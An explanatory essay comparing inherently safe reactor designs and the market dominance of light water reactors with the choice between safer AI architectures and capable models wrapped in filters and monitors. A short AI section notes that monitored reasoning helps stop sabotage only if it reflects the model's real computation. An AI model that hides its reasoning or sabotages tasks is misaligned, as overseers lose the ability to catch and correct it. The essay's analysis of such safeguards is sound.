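# Why intrinsically safer designs lose commercially, and what that implies for safer AI architectures

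## What makes a design intrinsically safe?

A design is intrinsically safe when physics or structure removes the hazard, so that safety doesn't depend on equipment switching on or people acting. The usual term for this in the nuclear literature is "inherently safe". The alternative is to accept the hazard and surround it with equipment, alarms and trained people. In the 1980s engineers in several countries designed reactors that would shut down and cool themselves without pumps, outside power or operators. Electric utilities went on buying, or considering, conventional reactors with more safety systems added. AI developers now face a similar choice between designs that limit what can go wrong and more capable designs with safeguards added afterwards, and the reactor record is some evidence of how such choices turn out.

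### How a reactor makes power, and why it stays hot

The most common commercial reactor is the light water reactor, "light" meaning ordinary water. Neutrons split uranium atoms in the fuel, and each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. The water both slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and carries the heat away.

In a pressurized water reactor, the water reaches about 615°F (324°C) without boiling because it is held at roughly 2,250 pounds per square inch, according to *Nuclear Power* (1992), a survey of reactor designs by a committee of the US National Research Council. The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, describes what happens next. Pumps with motors of 6,000 to 10,000 horsepower push the hot water through the tubes of a steam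 generator, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam turns a turbine, condenses back into water and returns to the steam generator. About a hundred support systems keep the two circuits running. In a boiling water reactor, the other common type, the water boils in the core itself.

A reactor's chain reaction is easy to stop. Control rods slide into the core, absorb neutrons, and stop atoms from splitting almost at once. But the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay, which control rods can't prevent. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 percent of full power immediately after shutdown. A large plant whose core produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power therefore still produces about 200 megawatts right after it shuts down.

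That figure drops quickly and then slowly, because the fuel holds a mixture of isotopes. The short-lived ones spend themselves within minutes or hours and leave the long-lived ones behind. Estimates differ somewhat. The chapter *Decay Heat*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook of 1992, has rounder and higher numbers than some textbooks:

| Time after shutdown | Energy Department handbook | Lower textbook figures |
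|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 7% (210 MW) | 6.5% (195 MW) |
| One hour | 2% (60 MW) | 1.5% (45 MW) |
| One day | 1% (30 MW) | 0.4% (12 MW) |

*Megawatts of heat for a core that ran at 3,000 megawatts (thermal).*

Even the small numbers at the bottom represent a lot of heat. Thirty megawatts will boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second, or more than 1,100 tonnes in a day. If nobody replaces that water and nothing else removes the heat, the fuel eventually melts and can release its radioactive contents. In *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, TEPCO, the company that ran the Japanese plant, attributes the accident to this failure to cool the fuel.

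### Removing a hazard, or guarding against it

Chemical engineering offers the clearest statement of the alternative. In 1974 a leak of hot, flammable liquid caused a huge explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England. Only a little of the liquid reacted on each pass, so the plant had to hold a great deal of it. Three years later Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz urged engineers to eliminate hazards where they could before relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them, according to the American chemical engineers' magazine CEP (2012).

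In one of Kletz's examples, a water spray is an active protection against fire because someone or something must turn it on, and the valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive because it works without anyone starting it, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Kletz wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the inherently safer answer is to build with material that does not burn. An engineer can make a design inherently safer by using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it, using it in a milder form, or leaving out the hazardous step.

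Reactor engineers adopted the idea and made it stricter. Their standard vocabulary comes from *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some three decades later, the IAEA still called it the most common reference for classifying passive systems. The document defines an inherent safety characteristic as a property of the basic materials or design concept that keeps a particular hazard from ever becoming a safety concern, whatever else happens in an accident. Such a characteristic has no failure probability to estimate, because it cannot fail. The drafters also wanted a definition that nobody could have applied to the Three Mile Island or Chernobyl plants based on the knowledge available before their accidents.

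A design can therefore be called inherently safe only with respect to a specific hazard. To make a whole plant inherently safe, designers would have to eliminate the fission products and their decay heat, the potential for power surges, and the energy stored in high temperatures, high pressures and reactive chemicals. The IAEA judged this impossible at practical reactor sizes and advised against calling any entire plant "inherently safe", though people often did so then and still do.

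Ordinary light water reactors already come close to intrinsic safety against one hazard, a runaway chain reaction. If the power rises, the fuel and water get hotter, the water becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, and the reaction weakens. Canada's CANDU-3, a heavy water design, relies on equipment to control the same hazard after a large pipe break. The loss of coolant would make the power climb by 50 to 100 percent per second, the National Research Council reported, and one of two independent shutdown systems would have to stop it.

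Decay heat is harder to deal with, and conventional plants manage it with added safeguards, which are devices, monitors or procedures around a system that remains hazardous without them. The pressurized water reactor in the NRC manual has four emergency systems for forcing water into the core, each suited to a different pressure. Three of them rely on pumps, in pairs so that one can fail, and on diesel generators in case the plant loses its normal power. The fourth needs no electricity, because it is a set of tanks in which compressed nitrogen pushes the water out as soon as reactor pressure falls far enough.

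They are a small instance of passive safety, in which gravity, natural circulation or stored energy replaces pumps and outside power. Westinghouse's AP-600, a 600-megawatt design of the late 1980s, used passive safety for most of its emergency cooling. A large water tank sits above the core and drains into it by gravity. A heat exchanger inside the tank removes decay heat by natural circulation, as hot water rises and cool water sinks. A second tank sits on top of the steel containment, the strong building meant to hold radioactive material if the core is damaged. This tank holds enough water to wet the shell for three days, while air flowing past carries the heat away. Some valves must still open automatically, but these systems need no operator action, pumps, diesel generators or fans.

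Passive safety differs from intrinsic safety because the hazard is still there and the protection can still fail. The IAEA sorted passive systems into four grades, ranging from solid barriers with no moving parts or fluids to systems that need a signal and a battery-powered valve to start but then run on natural forces. The agency warned that a higher grade did not mean a more reliable system, and that active equipment allows finer control during an accident. Kletz gave two examples of how easily natural circulation fails. At Three Mile Island, the core sat only slightly below the steam generators, and steam filled loops in the piping and blocked the flow that might have cooled the core. Another plant copied an earlier one but had floors ten feet apart instead of eight, and the extra height stopped the convection.

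An intrinsic solution to decay heat would leave no heat to remove. *The Ultimate Safe (U.S.) Reactor* (Gat and Daugherty, 1985) outlines such a design from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The reactor would burn fuel dissolved in molten salt and pump all 37 cubic metres of it through a processing plant every hour or so, removing fission products as fast as they formed. The core would then hold too little radioactive material to overheat after shutdown or to do much harm in a leak. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of assured cooling and with the Swedish PIUS design, which would absorb the heat in a huge reservoir of water.

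This was a paper concept, and Gat and Daugherty had not yet calculated whether the core would sustain a chain reaction. It would also move much of the hazard from the core to containers elsewhere on the site. The reactor would produce about 1.7 kilograms of fission products a day, which would still be hot when they went into the containers, so the containers would need their own cooling. Under the IAEA's definition, the core might count as intrinsically safe against decay heat, but the site as a whole would not.

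Defence in depth, as defined in the NRC's *Defense in depth*, means building several independent and redundant layers of protection so that safety never depends on any one of them, however robust. In a light water reactor, metal cladding encloses the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the coolant, and the containment encloses both. The containment has a steel liner against cracks in the concrete and water sprays to bring down the pressure. An engineer can put these layers around an intrinsically safe core, but doing so can reduce its cost advantage. Gat and Daugherty expected their reactor to be cheap partly because it would need no conventional containment, but a regulator committed to defence in depth has a reason to ask for one anyway.

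A reactor's tolerance of faults depends largely on its power density, the power produced per unit of core volume. Gat and Daugherty assumed 100 megawatts per cubic metre, which fits a 1,420-megawatt core into 14.2 cubic metres. At a tenth of that density, the same output would need 142 cubic metres. A core with lower power density has more material to absorb each unit of heat, so accidents unfold more slowly and people have longer to respond. But it needs a larger vessel and building for the same output, which makes the plant cost more. The National Research Council quotes Edwin Kintner, who chaired the utilities' steering committee for advanced light water reactors, as saying that in existing plants "sizes and power densities were pushed too far, too quickly", a view many of his colleagues shared.

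Intrinsically safer design can save money in chemical plants but add to the cost of nuclear reactors. Kletz's favourite method, using less of the dangerous material, shrinks the equipment in a chemical plant and often saves money. Lowering the power density of a reactor makes the equipment bigger.

### The same distinction in AI

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which engineers cannot read as they would a blueprint. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps towards a goal. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model has readable reasoning if those steps are in ordinary language and people or monitoring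 programs can inspect them.

Developers usually make such a system safe in much the same way as a conventional reactor. They train a model to be as capable as possible and to refuse harmful requests. Then they surround it with filters that block dangerous questions and answers, monitors that watch what an agent does, and people who approve risky steps. The filters and monitors are added safeguards, and several of them together are defence in depth, but the model itself can still do what they are meant to stop.

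A safer AI architecture is a design whose structure or training itself limits what can go wrong. One approach is to leave out the dangerous ability. *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, an online forum post, argues for this by analogy with nuclear reactors. Engineers arrange the fuel so that it cannot form a bomb, even in a meltdown, although a design with a smaller safety margin would be lighter and perform better. The post's AI equivalent is a narrow program that scores a list of possible actions against a fixed goal and picks the best. The program has no language it could use to ask for its freedom, and it cannot rewrite itself.

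I would not be enough, however, for the program to be simple.

The protection comes from the list of actions. A loop this crude will do harm as reliably as good if someone adds a harmful action to the list and scores it wrongly. A general language model has no such list. It can write almost anything, and an agent can do almost anything its tools allow.

Another approach is to keep the system's workings open to inspection, and readable reasoning is the main example. This is closer to what the IAEA calls transparent safety, meaning safety that people can easily see and understand, than to removing a hazard. Readable reasoning can help stop a plan for sabotage only if the written steps reflect what the model is really computing and a person or monitor notices the plan and acts on it.

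AI also has nothing like the thinning water that weakens a chain reaction. No law of physics guarantees that a model will stop when it starts to go wrong. A model that shuts down on request does so because training made that behaviour likely, and developers can test it only on a sample of the situations it will meet. The firmest limits come from ordinary engineering around the model. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot send an email. Few general-purpose AI designs would meet the IAEA's strict standard for an inherent characteristic, so "intrinsic" is a matter of degree here. Like "fault-tolerant" in the IAEA's advice, the word is meaningful only when comparing two specific designs.

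Such a comparison has to include the capability, money or time that someone gives up to get the safer design. AI researchers often call this the alignment tax. Suppose a standard model completes 80 of 100 tasks and a safer one completes 72. The tax is eight tasks, or a tenth of the standard model's output. If the safer model can catch up by using twice as much computing, the tax is the price of the extra computing. Kletz describes a similar tradeoff in industry. A bed of cold carbon purifies helium well, but the carbon can explode if too much oxygen gets in. Silica gel cannot burn, but it purifies helium less efficiently.

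Intrinsic safety does not always add cost. Kletz's smaller chemical plants were often cheaper as well as safer, and Westinghouse expected the AP-600 to need 60 percent fewer valves than a conventional plant of its size. For AI, the worry is that safety will greatly reduce usefulness. A reply to *Safe AIs through engineering principles* objects that a limited system would be "proportionately less useful", both for curing disease and for stopping other people from releasing a dangerous AI. One defence is that limited systems could do the same work more slowly, but the counterargument is that the same is true of slide rules and scratch paper.

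## How did light water reactors take the market?

Roughly 100 kinds of reactor were under study in 1955, when scientists met in Geneva to discuss peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to Di Nucci (2019), in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* reports that by the end of 1975 light water reactors dominated the world market, and the only potential competitor left was Canada's heavy water design, the CANDU.

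The best-known explanation comes from the economist Robin Cowan, who argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water won largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines. By the time other types were ready for sale, manufacturers and utilities had years of experience with light water and little with anything else. Economists call this lock-in, which means that a technology stays dominant because early adoption made it cheaper and better known, whether or not it was the best. If Cowan is right, a better reactor can lose just because it arrives late, and the intrinsically safe designs of the 1980s arrived later than any of light water's original rivals.

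Those rivals differed mainly in their coolant and their moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. Ordinary water does both jobs, but it also absorbs neutrons, so a light water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than the 0.7 percent found in nature. Britain and France built gas-graphite reactors, cooled by gas and moderated by graphite, which could run on natural uranium. Canada's reactors could too, because they used heavy water, which is made with a heavier isotope of hydrogen and absorbs very few neutrons. Several American designs used liquid sodium as the coolant.

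### How a worse technology can win

Cowan's account rests on two kinds of learning. One is learning by using: a technology gets better and cheaper as people build and run it. Cowan took the model from another economist, Brian Arthur. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a critique by Liebowitz and Margolis, gives Arthur's standard example. The first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. B improves faster and would be better than A once more than thirty buyers had adopted it. But the first buyer picks A, which improves A a little and gives the next buyer even more reason to pick it, so B never gets enough buyers to overtake A.

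Catching up with an incumbent can be expensive, even for a better design. Suppose that each doubling of the number of plants built cuts cost by 10 percent, so that plant number *n* costs 0.9 raised to the power log₂ *n*, times the cost of the first. An incumbent whose first plant cost 100 pays 90 for its second, 81 for its fourth and 53 for its 64th. A rival then appears with a better design, whose first plant costs 75. The rival learns at the same rate, so with equal experience it would always be a quarter cheaper. But customers compare current prices, and the incumbent now charges 53.

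| Rival's plant | Cost to build | Profit or loss at the incumbent's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.0 | −21.9 |
| 2nd | 67.5 | −14.4 |
| 4th | 60.8 | −7.6 |
| 8th | 54.7 | −1.5 |
| 10th | 52.9 | +0.3 |
| 64th | 39.9 | +13.3 |

*An invented example. The incumbent's first plant cost 100 and its 64th cost 53.1.*

The rival needs about ten plants to catch up, and it sells the first nine at a loss. These losses total about 68, more than the price of one of the incumbent's plants. Even if the incumbent builds nothing in the meantime, and ignoring interest, the rival only recovers its losses at around its 25th plant. Newcomers face similar losses wherever experience cuts costs, which may include AI hardware and software.

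The bill depends heavily on how much experience lowers costs. Cowan cites an estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing a first nuclear plant lowers the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and a second lowers it by another 4 percent. If learning more or less stopped there, the incumbent's cost would settle at about 84, and the rival's first plant would already be cheaper.

Cowan's other mechanism is learning about payoffs, which works even if no technology ever improves. Nobody knows in advance how well each type of reactor will perform, and the only way to find out is to build some. Cowan compares this to the multi-armed bandit, a probability problem about a slot machine whose arms pay out at different rates. A gambler who doesn't know the rates pulls one arm at a time, trying to win as much as possible over the whole game, with early winnings worth more than late ones.

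Suppose the gambler has pulled arm A many times and knows that it pays 60 percent of the time. Arm B actually pays 70 percent of the time, but the gambler starts out thinking that any rate is equally likely. B has a 9 percent chance of failing on both of the first two pulls. If that happens, the gambler's estimate for B falls to 25 percent, and for all but the most patient players the best move is to go back to A. A gambler who does so gets no new evidence about B and never learns that it pays more.

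Utilities have even less reason to experiment than the gambler does. A utility that tries an unfamiliar reactor bears the cost if it fails, while every other utility learns the result for free. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a later model of Cowan's in which a central planner who counted everyone's benefit from each experiment might avoid locking in the wrong technology.

### The Navy's reactor

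Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, developed two designs at once, one cooled by liquid sodium and one by pressurized water. Engineers at Oak Ridge had suggested water for two reasons, according to *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020). Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the core could be very compact, and navies already had long experience with water-filled pumps, pipes and valves.

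These are good reasons on a submarine, but they matter much less for a power station on land, which has plenty of room. A compact core also has a high power density, which leaves operators less time to respond in an accident.

Rickover at first preferred sodium coolant, which offered higher efficiency and silent pumps. But the sodium corroded the steel in part of the steam system, both in the prototype on land and in the submarine *Seawolf*, which Rickover had insisted on building at the same time. Repairs were difficult because sodium becomes highly radioactive in a reactor and reacts violently with water. The Navy eventually replaced *Seawolf*'s reactor with a pressurized water one. The water-cooled *Nautilus* had gone to sea in January 1955 and worked well. Di Nucci reports that by 1962 the Navy had 26 nuclear submarines and was building 30 more.

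Meanwhile, the Cold War was shifting civilian reactor work towards military needs. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. At the time, General Electric (GE) was designing a sodium-cooled reactor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear technology, in the hope that it would become the first economic power reactor. In April 1950 the project moved to the submarine programme, and the reactor became the prototype for *Seawolf*. Touran attributes the move partly to the worsening military situation and partly to the civilian goal having turned out to be harder than expected.

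The rivalry was also about prestige. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered the world American help with peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The fear of falling behind other countries came up repeatedly in congressional hearings in these years. The Soviet Union spoke of having 2,500 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960, and Britain began producing power on a commercial scale at Calder Hall in 1956.

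The United States wanted a large nuclear power station quickly, and Rickover already had most of what was needed to build one. Eisenhower had just cut the funding for an aircraft carrier reactor, a larger version of the submarine design. According to Cowan, Rickover would have preferred to keep the carrier project, but as a fallback he proposed turning it into a civilian plant, which would at least provide useful information for a future carrier. The AEC wanted to do more research first but lost the argument, and the plant was built at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

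Few people thought the pressurized water reactor was the best design for making cheap electricity. In 1954 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy looked at five types under development for civilian use and concluded that pressurized water was the least promising. But Di Nucci points out that it was the only one ready to build at full scale. Shippingport ran successfully, although Touran puts its capital cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. A group of New England utilities finished the next large pressurized water plant, Yankee Rowe, for 23 percent less than they had projected, and it reached full power in January 1961.

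### Selling light water abroad

In 1958 six Western European countries founded Euratom, an agency to develop nuclear power together. France hoped, among other things, that it would spread French gas-graphite reactors across the continent, but it became a route into Europe for American reactors instead.

Euratom and the United States ran a joint programme that favoured light water reactors and invited its first proposals in 1959. Under the terms Di Nucci describes, a plant qualified only if American research on its type was already advanced, which favoured light water over the French design. The US Export-Import Bank lent money for approved plants at preferential rates. Euratom could buy the fuel from the AEC and pay for it later, and the AEC guaranteed how much energy the fuel would deliver. The programme led to only three plants, but American manufacturers that took part had to license their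 designs to European companies or set up subsidiaries in Europe, so European industry learned to build light water reactors.

Fuel gave light water another advantage. The United States had built huge enrichment plants to make bombs, which gave it a near monopoly on enrichment among Western countries, and it sold enriched uranium at subsidised prices. Di Nucci considers this arguably the most important reason for light water's success. American reactor makers never had to build their own enrichment plants, an expense they could not have justified just to fuel power stations.

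Britain and France also chose their reactors for reasons that were not purely commercial. They picked gas-graphite because they lacked enriched uranium and wanted a reactor that could make plutonium for weapons. In Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg writes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and he ties their early lead to plutonium production. Their main competitor, the light water reactor, had been developed for submarines, so both designs had military origins.

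### Fixed prices and a rush of orders

American utilities still hesitated because nobody could tell them what a large nuclear plant would cost. In 1963 GE removed that worry by selling a New Jersey utility a complete plant, Oyster Creek, at a fixed price. Under this kind of agreement, known as a turnkey contract, GE would bear any extra costs. GE promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Cowan notes was 60 percent less than the AEC had quoted the year before.

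Westinghouse, which had built the Navy's pressurized water reactors, soon made similar offers. The two companies stopped in mid-1966, after selling 13 or 14 plants this way, depending on whether one counts a contract with a price ceiling. Together they lost more than $1 billion. Economists whom Di Nucci cites see the losses as an investment in learning by building, which the companies hoped to recover through profits on the next generation of plants.

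Utilities took the low prices as evidence of low costs. They placed another 44 orders in the year and a half after the fixed-price offers ended, even though they now had to pay for any overruns themselves, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history of the industry written for the US Department of Energy. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek started up in late 1969.

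Orders for light water reactors ran ahead of operating experience to an extent that Cowan calls "astounding". In 1968, the largest one with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

American utilities and the Europeans also treated each other's decisions as evidence for light water, though neither group had much operating evidence. The utilities took the Europeans' willingness to give up their own gas-graphite reactors as a good sign for light water, and the rush of American orders then reassured the Europeans. France sold its last gas-graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967 and turned to light water at home in 1969. Britain followed in 1979.

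### Was light water the worse reactor?

All this explains how a head start could have won light water reactors the market, but they might have won on their merits without the head start.

Early cost estimates do little to explain why light water reactors won. Between 1951 and 1953, several groups of American companies studied which reactors would make the cheapest electricity, and in 1954 Theodore Stern summarised their results. The boiling water reactor, a type of light water reactor, was cheapest at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour. The fast breeder, which is meant to make more fuel than it uses, was estimated at 6.5 mills, the pressurized water reactor at 6.8 and the sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 10.3. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

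J. A. Lane later compared cost estimates for seven types of reactor, using figures from the 1955 Geneva conference and after. Cowan points out in light water's defence that the light water estimates assumed rather small plants, when most engineers expected large ones to be cheaper. In 1957 the magazine *Nucleonics* printed a debate in which two experts defended natural uranium reactors and two others, one of whom worked for Westinghouse, defended enriched uranium reactors.

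Estimates this uncertain suggest that nobody knew which reactor was better, which fits Cowan's slot machine model well. They don't show that buyers ignored a reactor they knew to be better.

Later operating records offer firmer evidence. Cowan used international data up to 1987 on how much electricity reactors produced as a share of what they could have produced. Heavy water reactors did best. Light water looks much better if each country counts equally, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran their light water plants extremely well, but heavy water still comes out ahead. The figures don't account for differences in regulation, and they measure reliability, which is only one part of cost.

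It is very hard to prove that light water is inferior, although Cowan writes that it "is considered inferior to other technologies". Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor. To identify it, we would have to know how good gas-graphite or heavy water reactors would be today after the same decades of spending and practice. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that this makes such claims impossible to refute. They are right, but for the same reason no one can show that the winner was the best.

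Gillespie and colleagues are more favourable to light water, arguing that other types failed in the United States mainly because light water proved more economical and reliable in the AEC's experimental and demonstration plants. The alternatives' record does look bad. The sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, suffered equipment failures, and the AEC gave up on the concept in 1964. The reactor at Piqua, Ohio, which was cooled by an organic liquid, started up about two years after it was completed. The Fermi fast breeder near Detroit started in 1963 and partly melted its core in 1966.

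However, a single troubled prototype is weak evidence of what a design could have become. Light water plants benefited from the Navy's years of work on pumps, welds, valves and fuel, while the Hallam, Piqua and Fermi plants did not. Hallam's design also differed a good deal from the small experimental reactor that had worked. Still, the failures gave the AEC a sensible reason to stop spending money on these types.

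Gas-graphite is a harder case for Cowan, because it did get a long and well-funded trial. In 1955 the British government announced 12 nuclear plants totalling 1,500 to 2,000 megawatts, the first of them gas-graphite. The government roughly tripled the programme after the Suez crisis threatened Britain's oil. In 1965 it began a second programme based on an advanced version of the design that used enriched fuel. Di Nucci calls the result a "technological and commercial disaster". Britain sold only two reactors abroad, one to Italy and one to Japan.

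Some of the trouble came from how Britain organised the work. Five different groups of companies built five of the early plants and changed the design each time, so each plant was practically a prototype, which limited learning by using. British officials blamed cheap American loans and fuel for the lost exports, with some justification. The advanced reactors also improved, and Cowan found that since the mid-1980s they had looked better than other types for reliability and availability. Still, Britain spent heavily on gas-graphite for two decades and got little commercial return, so a lack of early support cannot fully explain why the technology lost.

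Another problem with the learning story is that light water plants became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. Gillespie and colleagues find that real construction costs in the United States rose by an average of 14 percent a year between plants begun in the mid-1960s and plants begun in the mid-1970s. They call this a "reverse learning curve" and link it to construction delays, whose likely causes include inexperienced buyers, new safety rules and larger, more complicated designs.

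Zimmerman's estimate suggests that some learning may have taken place, and operators certainly got better at keeping plants running. But American utilities did not see costs fall as neatly as in the worked example. They kept buying light water reactors in the 1960s because they expected cheaper plants and felt reassured that everyone else had made the same choice. What utilities learned about payoffs, or believed they had learned, probably explains more of the outcome than falling costs do.

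### Do markets really lock in bad technologies?

Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in happens much. Liebowitz and Margolis list nuclear reactors among the popular examples, along with typewriter keyboards and video recorders, and argue that people use the idea too loosely. They accept that early choices often last without doing any harm, and that they often turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. In their view, a market has failed only if a better option was available, someone knew or could have found out that it was worth the cost, and people still didn't take it.

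By that standard, the adoption of light water reactors was probably not a market failure. No utility in the early 1960s could have known that another reactor was worth waiting for, because cost estimates were as uncertain as the ones Stern summarised and there was little operating experience to check them against.

They also argue that the owner of a better technology can sell the early units cheaply and recover the money later, when experience has made the technology profitable. In the worked example, an investor who believed in the rival would cover the loss of 68 and collect the profits after the 25th plant. Their favourite case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for two years, but VHS overtook it within months of launching because VHS tapes ran longer and customers wanted to record whole films and football games.

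Reactors are a poor match for the tape example. A customer could see in the shop that one tape ran longer than another, but a utility had to wait years for a plant to be finished and many more to learn whether it was good. The sums were also far larger. GE and Westinghouse used the strategy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, but Gillespie and colleagues note that both companies could absorb losses that other interested companies could not. The strategy favors designs with rich sponsors, and the best design may not have one.

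Buyers and sellers can also anticipate lock-in and try to exploit it. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway track widths, which found that railway companies understood that early adoption leads to more adoption and tried to establish their own preferred width. GE's fixed prices look like a similar attempt.

The critics' evidence is also mostly about private markets. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior technologies in private markets, but they added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Most of the decisions that put light water ahead were made in nonmarket contexts. The Navy picked the design, the federal government built Shippingport and subsidised the fuel, and a treaty organisation helped bring the reactors to Europe. Private companies took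 their big risk on the technology only in 1963, after the government had spent more than a decade developing it.

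## What were the intrinsically safe reactors, and what became of them?

American utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, and by 1983 they had cancelled 58 that were on order or under construction. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made a recovery look even less likely. In 1981 the Institute for Energy Analysis in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked a private foundation to fund a study of whether more forgiving reactors could bring the industry back. Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the work. *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984) recommended building a prototype of an inherently safe reactor.

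They did not think existing reactors were dangerous. Changes made since Three Mile Island had cut the chance of a core melt by a factor of three to six on average, and most plants now met the NRC's proposed safety goal of a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. At that rate, a world with 500 reactors would have one core melt every 20 years. With ten times as many reactors, which they thought possible in the next century, there would be one every two years. Even then, they expected improved light water reactors to be safe enough, though these would cost about 20 percent more to build.

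Weinberg and colleagues gave two main reasons for building an alternative to light water reactors. Estimates of accident risk would always be uncertain, because they depend on how often devices fail and how well operators react. Each round of safety improvements had also made light water reactors more complicated and expensive. A reactor that was safe because of a few simple features might cost less, and the public could see for itself why it was safe.

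The study looked at some unusual ideas, including one Westinghouse had considered in 1981, a reactor 2,100 feet underground that the weight of the water above would keep under pressure. It ranked PIUS, a Swedish design, first and a small gas-cooled reactor second. It urged the government and private investors to build a prototype of about 100 megawatts, which it expected to cost some $500 million and take 10 to 12 years. The study answered the worry that a safer reactor would undermine the existing industry by arguing that the industry had few American sales left to lose.

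Nobody built a PIUS reactor, and the United States did not build a prototype of the gas-cooled design. The most dramatic demonstration of this kind of safety took place in an experimental reactor that had been running since 1964.

### PIUS: a core in a pool of borated water

The Swedish manufacturer ASEA-ATOM (later ABB Atom) began work on a light water reactor called PIUS ("process inherent ultimate safety") in 1979, during a Swedish moratorium on nuclear power. The company wanted the reactor to survive equipment failures, operator errors, earthquakes and sabotage for at least a week without anyone doing anything.

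The core sits at the bottom of a concrete vessel, whose cavity in the 1984 version was 13 metres wide and 35 metres high. The vessel is full of cold water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Hot water from the core rises through a tall pipe and passes through steam generators, and pumps return it to the core. This circuit is open to the surrounding pool at the top and bottom, with no valve or wall in between. Each opening has a honeycomb of tubes called a density lock, in which hot water floats on the colder, heavier pool water without mixing much.

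The pumps keep the pool water out of the core. Water weighs about 990 kilograms per cubic metre at the pool's 50°C, but only about 770 at the circuit's 270°C. Over a column 30 metres high, the difference in pressure is 30 × 9.8 × 220, or about 65,000 pascals, a little over half an atmosphere. The cold water therefore always tends to push in from below. In normal operation, the pumps run at the speed at which the pressure lost to flow through the core and pipe balances this difference, so the boundary in each lock stays still.

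If the pumps stop, the balance disappears. Pool water rises through the lower lock into the core, where its boron stops the chain reaction. Decay heat then warms the water, which rises through the upper lock into the pool while colder water replaces it. If the pool's own cooling also fails, the pool eventually boils and releases steam through a relief valve. The roughly 3,000 cubic metres of water would last about a week, after which fire engines could top up the pool. In the IAEA's terms, this is passive rather than inherent safety, but it needs very little equipment.

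Weinberg and colleagues reported that several dozen experts had failed to find a sequence of events that would seriously damage the core. Even sabotage looked difficult, because a huge plug would cover the reactor and the tools for moving it would be kept in pieces at another site. Assembling them would take at least two days.

The experts worried about whether the boundaries between hot and cold water would stay in place, because a reactor that shut down at every small disturbance would be safe but of little use to a utility. The density locks were about 1.5 metres high to allow for small variations, and they were stable in computer simulations, but the model was complicated and nobody was sure it was right. Critics also doubted that the concrete vessel would be affordable, or that workers could easily repair machinery under so much water.

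The best test of the idea was ATLE, a loop that ASEA-ATOM built and heated with electricity instead of nuclear fuel. It was a scale model of SECURE, a smaller relative of PIUS meant to heat buildings. Reisch (2007), in *Unusual Concepts of Nuclear Power Reactors*, reports that the loop verified the basic design characteristics. This was good evidence that the water would flow as planned, but the loop could not show how a full-size plant would run from day to day or what it would cost.

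By around 1990, ABB had partners in Italy, South Korea, China and the United States, according to the reactor technology appendix in the National Academies' *Nuclear Energy*. In October 1989, the company asked the NRC for an early opinion on whether its PIUS design, which had by then grown to 640 megawatts, could be licensed. The NRC began the review in June 1991 but gave three other designs higher priority, according to *Closeout and Status of the PIUS Preapplication Review* (Taylor, 1994).

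One concern was that PIUS had no control rods. Operators would control the power by changing the boron concentration and temperature of the water around the core. The NRC decided that the lack of rods need not rule out the design, but ABB would have to prove that it was as safe as a reactor with them. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the NRC also found that the passive shutdown system had too little backup, and the designers added more.

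In June 1993 the NRC told its staff to write up what they had done and stop until ABB applied to have the design certified. Taylor, the agency's top staff official, closed the review in April 1994 with only a limited part of it complete, and ABB never applied.

### The gas-cooled reactor: a core too small to melt

Helium cools the modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, or MHTGR, in normal operation, but the reactor can lose all its helium without the fuel getting hot enough to release much radioactivity. It therefore has no emergency cooling system. General Atomics, a company in San Diego, developed the American version with money from the Department of Energy. Interatom developed a similar reactor in West Germany.

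The fuel is uranium oxide spheres less than a millimetre across, each coated in several layers of carbon and silicon carbide. In the German design, each graphite ball holds thousands of these particles, and the balls sit in a loose heap called a pebble bed. The American design packs the particles into graphite blocks instead. According to Time's *A Chernobyl-Proof Reactor?*, the particles stay intact up to about 3,600°F (1,980°C), and the small size and layout of an 80-megawatt version would keep them below about 2,900°F (1,590°C).

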